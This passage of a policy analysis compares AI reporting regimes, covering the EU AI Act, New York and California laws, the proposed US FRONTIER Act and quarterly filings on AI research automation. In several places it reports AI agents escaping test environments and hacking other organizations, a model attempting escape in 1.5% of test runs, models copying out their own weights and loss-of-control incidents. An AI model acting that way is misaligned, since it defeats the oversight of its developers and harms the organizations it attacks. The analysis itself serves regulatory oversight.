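Other critics oppose separate state rules altogether. Wiley calls New York's law "another unique state standard," and IAPP notes that Hochul acted despite a White House order that sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) announced that Bonta had joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing federal efforts to override such laws.

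The burden of filing under separate state rules looks modest so far. A developer could often send New York and California the same summary, and an incident report that met New York's 72-hour deadline would also meet California's 15-day deadline. The burden would grow if each state wrote its own form with its own definitions. Bankers have a similar complaint about reporting categories that do not match their ledgers. States could avoid that extra work by agreeing on a common form, as the three federal bank agencies do.

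California and New York both allow a federal alternative to their incident reports. California's emergency office can designate a federal rule that is at least as strict, and a developer that complies with it satisfies the state's incident requirements. The office cannot do the same for the quarterly summary. Unless Congress overrides the state duty, developers would have to keep sending the summary to California even if they filed a much better one with the federal government.

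## The EU AI Act's documentation duties for general-purpose models

Unlike the American laws, the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, mainly requires developers to keep a file on each of their general-purpose models and hand it over when officials ask. A voluntary code of practice adds reports that companies send without being asked, and one of its rules comes close to requiring a periodic filing. The Act's duties began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, could not enforce them until a year later.

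### A file for each model

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires developers to draw up technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request the file, as can national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) sets the minimum contents:

- a general description, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters
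- the design of the model and its training process, with the reasons for the main choices
- the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected it
- the compute used for training and the training time
- the model's energy consumption, known or estimated

The energy figure could be a rough check on the compute figure, since a developer that reported half its true compute would have trouble explaining its electricity use. But a developer that does not know a model's energy use may estimate it from the compute, and that estimate can't expose a mistake in the compute figure.

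Companies that build products on a model get a shorter document. It must cover the items in Annex XII, including the model's use policies, the software it needs and the maximum size of its inputs. The annex does not list training compute, energy use or test results, although Article 53 requires the document to give these companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare either document unless the model is in the Act's highest risk class. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

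The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns these lists into a Model Documentation Form. The form marks which entries are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. It looks more like a call report than anything in the American AI laws, but a company that has signed the code keeps the completed form rather than filing it. The AI Office gets entries only on request. It must state its legal basis and purpose, and can ask only for items that are "strictly necessary" for its tasks at the time. The AI Office therefore needs a reason to ask before it sees the figures, whereas a bank supervisor can spot a problem while reading a routine filing.

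The Commission has some power to improve the documentation without new legislation. Article 53 lets it set methods for measuring compute and energy, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable," and amend both annexes as technology changes. California's emergency office has no such power over the summaries it receives. However, both annexes cover individual models, so the Commission probably could not use them to demand company-wide figures such as total compute.

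### Notice at 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk," meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, and the Commission is reviewing it, according to its overview, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. For most large models, the developer learns this before the model meets the threshold, so the two weeks start from that earlier date. *Recital 112*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance.

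The developer in the earlier example decides in March to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, starting on July 1. At 4 × 10^19 operations per second, the run passes the 10^25 threshold after 250,000 seconds, or about three days. But as soon as the developer commits to the run, it knows that the run will pass the threshold. If it commits on March 20, its notice is due on April 3, 12 days before the first email under the Commerce Department's proposal.

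The European threshold is also low enough to include the ten experiments of 0.9 × 10^26 operations that the American proposal would have missed. Each is nine times the threshold, though the Act may exempt experiments on models that never reach the market.

A notice need only include the information that shows the model meets the threshold. The developer can add arguments that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject these arguments, and can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody has notified it of the model. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

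Article 55 adds four duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Annex XI also requires the technical documentation to include evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing. None of these provisions sets a recurring deadline for sending anything to the AI Office.

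### The Model Report

The Code of Practice fills in much of what Article 55 leaves open. Its Safety and Security chapter requires a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report covers:

- the model's capabilities and tendencies, how the company trained it, and how it is used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models
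- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that judgment would no longer hold
- the results of the risk assessment and evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safety and security measures
- reports from independent outside evaluators, if there were any
- developments that change the wider risk, such as a much more efficient architecture

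The random samples are a good idea because they let an official see what a test involved and whether the answers deserve the company's score. Five samples are too few to reliably reveal rare behavior. If a model tries to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in one set of experiments, a batch of five will include an attempt only about 7% of the time.

The report goes to the AI Office without redactions, except where national security laws require them. A company acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days late if it promptly provides an interim version. The interim version must explain why the company is going ahead with the release.

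In the example, training ends on August 5. If the developer releases the model on October 1, the AI Office will have known since April that the model was coming, but the developer could have used it internally for eight weeks before the Model Report was due. If the developer never releases the model, the code sets no deadline for the report.

### How close the code comes to a periodic filing

After release, a company must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. A serious incident or a change in the model's tools or use can be enough. The code also requires a company to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for models among its most capable on the market.

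The six-month rule does not require an update if the model has not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed.

These exceptions are reasonable for reports about products, since a new risk assessment of an unchanged model would often repeat the old one. But they also mean the AI Office can't count on receiving a report on any particular date.

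Suppose a developer releases a better model every four months. Each model would probably drop out of the group of the developer's most capable models before six months had passed, so the rule might never require an update. The AI Office would get three Model Reports a year, almost as many as a bank's four call reports, but their dates would depend on the developer's launch plans. Another developer that released nothing for a year and left its public model unchanged might also owe no update, even if it had trained three larger models for its own use.

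The larger difference from a call report is that each Model Report covers a single model, and no return covers the whole company. A developer could document the compute behind every model it sells and still reveal little about its total compute, since most research and development compute goes to experiments and other work. The code's closest question to research automation is about using a model to develop other models. But it calls for a description, so two companies could answer with figures that can't be compared, or with no figures at all.

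Incident reports follow a separate timetable. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm and is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying out of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
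| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Unlike SB 53, the code requires companies to report the theft of a model's weights even if no one has been hurt. It also covers cases where a model copies out its own weights.

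These rules apply only to companies that have signed the code. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, while Elon Musk's X signed only the Safety and Security chapter and Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the Act, and Article 53 requires companies outside the code to show compliance by other adequate means. But the six-month rule appears in the code, not the Act, so Meta has no duty to follow it.

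### What officials can demand

The Commission's powers to request information and inspect are much stronger than the routine reporting requirements. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55 and any other information it needs to assess a company's compliance. A request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers can answer for it, but the company remains responsible. Unlike a call report, the answer does not need to be signed by a finance chief or director.

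The Commission could try to create a periodic filing by sending every developer the same request each quarter. That would produce comparable figures, but the legal basis is doubtful. Each request has to be for assessing compliance, and a company could object that the Commission was collecting statistics without a specific question about its conduct.

If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations.

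The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including every level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials can also make the company stop logging their activity, so that it can't learn which tests they ran. An outside expert's independence can be challenged, and the Commission must examine any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

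European officials have the legal power to examine a frontier model more closely than any American regulator can under the laws described so far, but they have few people to do it. In late July the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The scientific panel adds 60 experts, but most are academics who serve as advisers. A small unit would benefit more than a large one from regular figures that helped it decide which company to examine first.

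*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A company can also be fined for refusing a request for information or giving a misleading answer, even if it has broken no other rule.

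The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026. To support enforcement, the AI Office has launched a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Reports through either channel could give officials the reason they need to request a file. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance (European Commission, 2025). This grace period matters less each month because developers have since replaced most of their leading models.

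In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to simplify it. The Commission's updated text marks amended passages and shows none in Articles 52, 53, 91 or 92. A change in supervision affects frontier developers more. The AI Office now oversees AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, so one body can examine both the product and its model.

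### Models in testing

Two exclusions in Article 2 could exempt some of the most important models from all these duties and powers. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development." Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions."

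Lee and Chaudhry argue in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the Act does not cover models still in research until they go on the market. They rely on Article 2(8) and on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A recital (one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act) supports them. It says that the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. On this reading, a company whose unreleased model breaks out of a test may have broken hacking or data protection laws, but not the AI Act.

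The opposite reading relies on Article 55, which covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Article 52 requires notice when a developer learns that a model will pass the threshold, which can be months before the model is ready to sell. Neither provision would make much sense if the Act ignored everything before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people familiar with the matter who said escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

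The Commission may not be able to rely on the exception for testing in real world conditions when a model escapes a simulated test and attacks a real company, even though the attack happens outside the laboratory. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A developer can answer that it planned a simulated test and that the model left the simulation by accident. The definition therefore seems to let a company escape the rules because its containment failed, which would be an odd result.

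The two readings can be partly reconciled. A developer that intends to sell a model in Europe has to notify the Commission early, and once the model is on sale, its risk assessment must cover what happened during development. The AI Office could then ask about an escape months before release. These duties would not cover a model that the developer abandons or keeps for itself. For such a model, the case for exemption seems stronger during testing than after the company starts using it.

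### Models that stay inside the company

Internal use differs from research because employees rely on the model in their daily work. The Act treats a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act could therefore cover a frontier model that a company uses to run its business, even if no customer uses it.

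This argument has two weaknesses. First, it depends on a recital, and recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties that its articles do not contain. Second, the Act counts a company's own use of a system as "putting into service" only if that use is in the Union. Most frontier developers are American, and one that ran an internal model only in California, for work done there, could argue that it had put nothing into service in the Union.

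The Commission can also cover some of these models through its guidelines, which count a model as on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A model that monitors a chatbot's conversations for misuse might qualify. The case is less clear for a model that writes code for the chatbot or produces training data for the chatbot's next version, because the company could have used people or an older model instead.

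A model used only for AI research has the best claim to the scientific research exemption, although such models most worry people who fear AI progress running out of control. The Commission could argue that a company improving its own products is not doing science for its own sake. The recital on research supports that argument because it treats "product-oriented" research separately and exempts it only until the model goes on the market or into service. No court has settled where scientific research ends and product development begins. A periodic filing requirement that explicitly covered internal models would avoid most of this dispute.

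### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these questions concerns incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organizations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by July 31, two days before its powers took effect.

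The AI Office sent companies formal requests after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models, but did not name any. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On October 9 the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The agenda also included AI systems that improve themselves, on which the Act requires no regular figures.

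The requests could give the Commission far more detail than a routine filing would. But they came after the companies had disclosed the hacks, so officials knew what to ask about. The same powers would be much less useful if nobody outside the company knew about an escape.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has not confirmed this. Stanciuc reports that a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organizations. Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, but the reported plans do not cover Google.

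A formal investigation would be slow to settle the dispute over testing. The Commission would first have to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. If the Commission then imposed a fine, the company could challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority over what the research exemption covers.

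## The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would make California's quarterly summary a federal requirement. It would also let a federal official reject a company's proposed filing schedule and prescribe the format of its filings. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026. BillTrack50 lists six sponsors, three from each party.

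### From a 269-page draft to a narrower bill

The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. They wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before introducing anything, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft also dealt with AI literacy, content moderation and layoffs caused by AI.

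The sponsors changed a good deal between the draft and the bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's provisions, which differ from the bill's as follows.

| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| A model deceiving its developer | Not a reportable incident | Reportable if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
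| Licensed outside verifier | All large developers | Only very large developers |
| Registration of owners | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | None |
| Override of state law | Three years, for laws specifically regulating model development | No end date, for laws on risk disclosure, outside checks and incident reporting |

The shorter deadline and the registration requirement bring the bill closer to New York's law. Dropping the whistleblower section makes the filings less reliable, since employees are often the only people who could tell that a summary was wrong. State whistleblower laws would probably remain in force because they fall outside the three subjects on which the bill overrides state law.

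### Which companies would file

The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, including any later training. It then sorts developers by revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a safety framework, yearly audit, quarterly summary and registration |
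| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also assessments by a licensed verifier |

Counting spending improves on California's revenue test. A startup that earned $60 million over three years and spent $1.2 billion on AI would have to produce the federal summary but would fall far below California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

However, a company has to meet both tests to count as "large." An independent lab that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not qualify, so it would never have to file a quarterly summary. It would have to issue a transparency report only if it made a model available to others. The bill would therefore exempt a lab that kept all its models to itself from both requirements, even though outsiders know least about this kind of company.

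A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is odd because the bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let developers build more capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

### The quarterly summary

At least every three months, a large developer would have to send the Under Secretary "a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks arising from internal use." Unlike California's "any assessment," this wording implies that an assessment must exist, so a company that sent nothing for a quarter would be breaking the law.

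The bill does not clearly require a new assessment each quarter. In the earlier example, the developer assessed a model in January and gave it much more freedom in April. The developer might try to summarize the January assessment again in June, though this would put on record that it had not reassessed the model.

A developer could propose another "reasonable schedule," but the Under Secretary would have to agree to it, whereas in California a company only has to notify the state. The Under Secretary could therefore bargain, for example by accepting a filing every six months if the company promised to report any major expansion of a model's permissions within a week.

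The bill also requires the Under Secretary to review the reports developers submit through this channel, whereas California's office doesn't have to read the summaries it receives. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports submitted under the bill.

Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a summary filed 30 days late could cost $30 million. A developer that lied in its summary might escape the FRONTIER Act's fines, because the bill's ban on knowingly false statements by developers covers the public transparency report but not the confidential summary. The general federal law against lying to officials would still apply. This is nearly the reverse of the banking provisions described earlier, under which a bank that deliberately files nothing risks less than one that lies. No officer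 would have to sign the summary.

### Could officials turn the summary into a form?

The Under Secretary "may" issue regulations on the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for the reports and submissions that the bill requires. The Under Secretary could use this power to require a template in which every developer lists the models it uses internally, the date and method of each assessment, and its conclusion on each type of catastrophic risk. An official could then see immediately if a company had left out a model.

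It is less clear that a power over formats includes a power to demand new figures. The bill lets the Under Secretary require additional information by regulation in incident reports and in the report that a very large developer files after a verifier's assessment. The provision on quarterly summaries has no such phrase, and a court could take the omission as deliberate. Officials could answer that "approaches" covers methods of measurement. But a company that had never counted its models' escape attempts could reply that a summary can't include what the assessment left out.

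Officials might do better to use the safety frameworks. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for them. These could oblige large developers to assess their internal models every quarter and to measure, for example, escape attempts per 1,000 runs or the hours that models worked unsupervised. Each developer would have to follow its framework, and the yearly auditor would check that it had. A format rule could then specify where each figure goes in the summary.

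Together, these powers would probably support a standardized form on the risks of internal use without a new statute. The form would still be vulnerable because the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to create one, companies could challenge it in court, and a later Under Secretary could withdraw it after public notice and comment. Congress could remove most of the legal doubt by adding the phrase about additional information to the provision on summaries.

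### No line for compute

The bill uses compute and spending thresholds to define which companies it covers, but it does not require them to report either figure, even in their registrations or transparency reports. Each developer would determine for itself whether it had passed 10^26 operations or the spending thresholds.

Officials would also get no notice before training began, which the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required. A model that finished training in August might first appear in a summary at the end of September, if the company's assessment covered it.

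Rules on formats or frameworks could fill only part of this gap. Officials could plausibly require a risk assessment to include the compute used for a model, since it is relevant to what that model can do. It would be harder to justify demanding a company's total compute, how it divides that compute between research and customers, or the share of research that AI systems perform. Minor incidents would also go uncounted unless the framework rules required companies to count them. It would be safer for the statute to require periodic compute reports as a separate duty.

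### Incidents, audits and registration

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

Unlike California's law, the bill makes the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control reportable even if no one is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below California's threshold but would probably count as a loss of control under the federal bill. If OpenAI did lose control of its agents more than 80 times, as California alleges, the bill might have required it to file dozens of reports. The bill still does not define "loss of control". *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the attack, one sponsor,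 Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to add wording on containing models.

The public transparency report resembles California's but must include machine-readable data. In principle, researchers could then compare companies automatically, as they can with call reports. The requirement is carelessly drafted, because it applies to "the summaries described in this subsection," and the subsection doesn't describe any. Machine-readable files would also be of limited use if each company chose its own field names, so the Under Secretary would need to set a format here too.

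Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether each large developer had followed its own framework. The auditor would have access to records, systems and staff, though the developer could restrict copying and note-taking. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The bill is inconsistent about which version of the audit report the Under Secretary would receive. One provision calls for a redacted copy, while another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

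Registration is the only filing for which the bill lists the basic facts required. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement of its names, offices, owners and contacts. A privately held company would have to identify everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold would be 50%. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day.

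The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered companies, so the public could see which ones should be filing summaries. The registration fees would cover only the cost of the registry, and the bill provides no money for experts to read the summaries.

### Licensed verifiers

The Under Secretary would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess very large developers. California's SB 813 also provides for IVOs. An IVO would judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough, including for models the company used only internally, whereas the yearly auditor checks whether the company kept its promises.

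The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge the plan. The developer would then report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original assessment. If new evidence overturned an earlier finding of adequate safety, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

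This is the closest the bill comes to a bank examination, but the developer would choose and hire its own examiner. The standard is also hard to apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its probability and size. If a model had a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths, its expected toll would be 100 deaths. An IVO that expected the model to save 200 lives through medical research could approve it, while one that expected it to save 50 would have to object. Developers would therefore have a reason to hire the more optimistic IVO.

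The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had deliberately misreported the risk. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

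There is a case for limiting IVOs' liability, because one catastrophe could leave an IVO owing many times what it is worth. Without a limit, few organizations might enter the market, and insurers might refuse to cover them. But the fear of being sued makes auditors careful, and this bill removes nearly all of it. It forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting facts but sets no fine for doing so, which leaves the loss of a license as the main punishment. A cap on damages, or immunity only for IVOs that had taken reasonable care, would protect the market while giving IVOs more reason to be careful. Victims could still sue the developer.

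IVO assessments would also start late. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due on August 28. If the first IVO got its license at the end of 2027, developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. Quarterly summaries could begin in the fall of 2027, so for well over a year they could be the government's main regular source of information on internal models.

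### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

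An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. No similar requirement applies to the quarterly summary, so officials could read an alarming summary and do nothing, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did for months.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would gain a right to a hearing and to judicial review of final orders. In return, the government would have explicit power to stop work on a model that the developer had not released.

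### What would happen to state laws

The sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Washington Legal Foundation article (2026) argues that Congress is the right place to override state AI laws, because lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time and challengers must prove each one unconstitutional.

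Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the June draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a much broader ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum notes.

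The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the Act's three subject areas. "New" could mean obligations created after the bill passed, which would spare SB 53, or any obligation that federal law does not already impose. The sponsors say they want uniformity, which suggests the second reading, but the bill's text does not settle the question.

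If the bill did override existing laws, it would do so immediately, but several of its own duties would start later. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports, and companies would have a year to publish their frameworks. During that time, developers might have no state or federal duty to report incidents. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties began.

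States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue. But a state probably could not require developers to file a quarterly compute return to monitor catastrophic risk.

The bill would override state filing requirements but does not guarantee a common federal form to replace them. It also drops the three-year limit that would have made Congress reconsider the arrangement.

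### After the November elections

In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee, with the introduced text as the latest version. Subramanyam had pushed for a committee to consider it that month. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor.

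The bill also competed with other proposals. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes talks between Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune on a separate Senate safety bill. OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and House Democrats were discussing a select committee on AI with subpoena power.

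Democrats then won both chambers, and they take control on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act expires if it does not become law before the current Congress ends. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it and could rewrite it. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with lawmakers asking how companies test their models and decide how to use them.

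President Trump could still veto a new version. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) thinks the threat of a veto favors a lighter law. By WilmerHale's count in mid-November, Democrats had won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 34 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans.

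A strong override of state law might attract Republicans but drive away Democrats who want to keep their states' rules. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the elections could produce a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. In that case, large developers might have to file a quarterly summary with the federal government as well as with California and New York.

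## Quarterly filings on the automation of AI research

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor any law described so far would make developers regularly report how much of their research is done by AI systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that called SB 53 inadequate as a national standard, wants Congress to require such a report every quarter. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, combines these filings with minimum standards for safety frameworks and government examinations of whether developers meet those standards. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish figures on the automation of their research, and their experience gives a fair idea of how well the filings would work.

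### A timetable borrowed from company reports

ARI took its timetable from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Public companies send the SEC a quarterly financial report, Form 10-Q, and use Form 8-K to announce important events between reports, generally within four business days. Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require an 8-K. Others, including cyberattacks since 2023, require one only if they are "material," which roughly means a reasonable investor would care.

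Under the blueprint, a developer would report each quarter on the automation of its research, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. The report of a material change would give the measured increase in automation and any responses that increase had triggered under the developer's own safety framework.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes adding an AI-incident item to the SEC's 8-K form and a permanent AI section to annual reports. Those forms serve investors, though, and a company whose agents took over much of its research might have little to tell investors if its profits did not change. ARI's filings would go to the government, which needs a different test of what is material, but the blueprint does not provide one.

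This is a serious gap because automation tends to grow gradually. OpenAI's agents overtook its research staff in total working hours over the summer of 2026, but no single day was an obvious turning point. A regulator could require a notice whenever a reported share rises ten percentage points above its level in the last filing, or whenever a company stops requiring human approval for some type of action. The government would then have learned within days that the developer in the earlier example had let its model launch training runs without a person's approval.

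Strauss and colleagues note that the Trump administration wants to move away from quarterly reporting for public companies. Even if less frequent reporting suits companies in other industries, three months is a long time in AI research. OpenAI's median researcher used about four times as much AI, measured in dollars, in October as in mid-August.

### Who would file, and what they would report

A developer would have to file if it had trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the rule would have no revenue test, so it would cover a lab that spent billions and sold nothing. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, running 40,000 chips for 87 days, as in the earlier example, would cost about $167 million, so most companies that met the compute threshold would for now meet the spending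 threshold too. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with one based on capabilities.

Each quarterly filing would cover four categories of research activity, which Congress would write into the statute. The blueprint calls them "broad functions" but names only the one for safety, evaluation, and oversight. Regulators would set the subcategories, measurement rules, and deadlines.

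Congress could draw on existing lists for the other three. OpenAI sorts its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI with six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Neither list has a separate category for safety, because safety research goes through the same steps as other research. An agent that writes code for a safety test is doing both safety work and building. The statute would have to specify how to classify such work, or companies could count it twice or choose the category that suited them.

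Within each category, the filing would rely on measures that an outsider can audit, mainly the share of compute devoted to autonomous work, but also the share of autonomous outputs that a person examines. Companies could add their own estimates, such as the hours researchers would have needed to do the same work, but only as a supplement.

The filing would also report the state of human review against a test of meaningful oversight. Its conditions include:

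- whether people can and do step in before an AI system's outputs or actions become part of wider research
- whether the amount and speed of the work still let a supervisor properly assess each distinct action
- whether the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe
- whether the review procedures keep people in control of autonomous decisions

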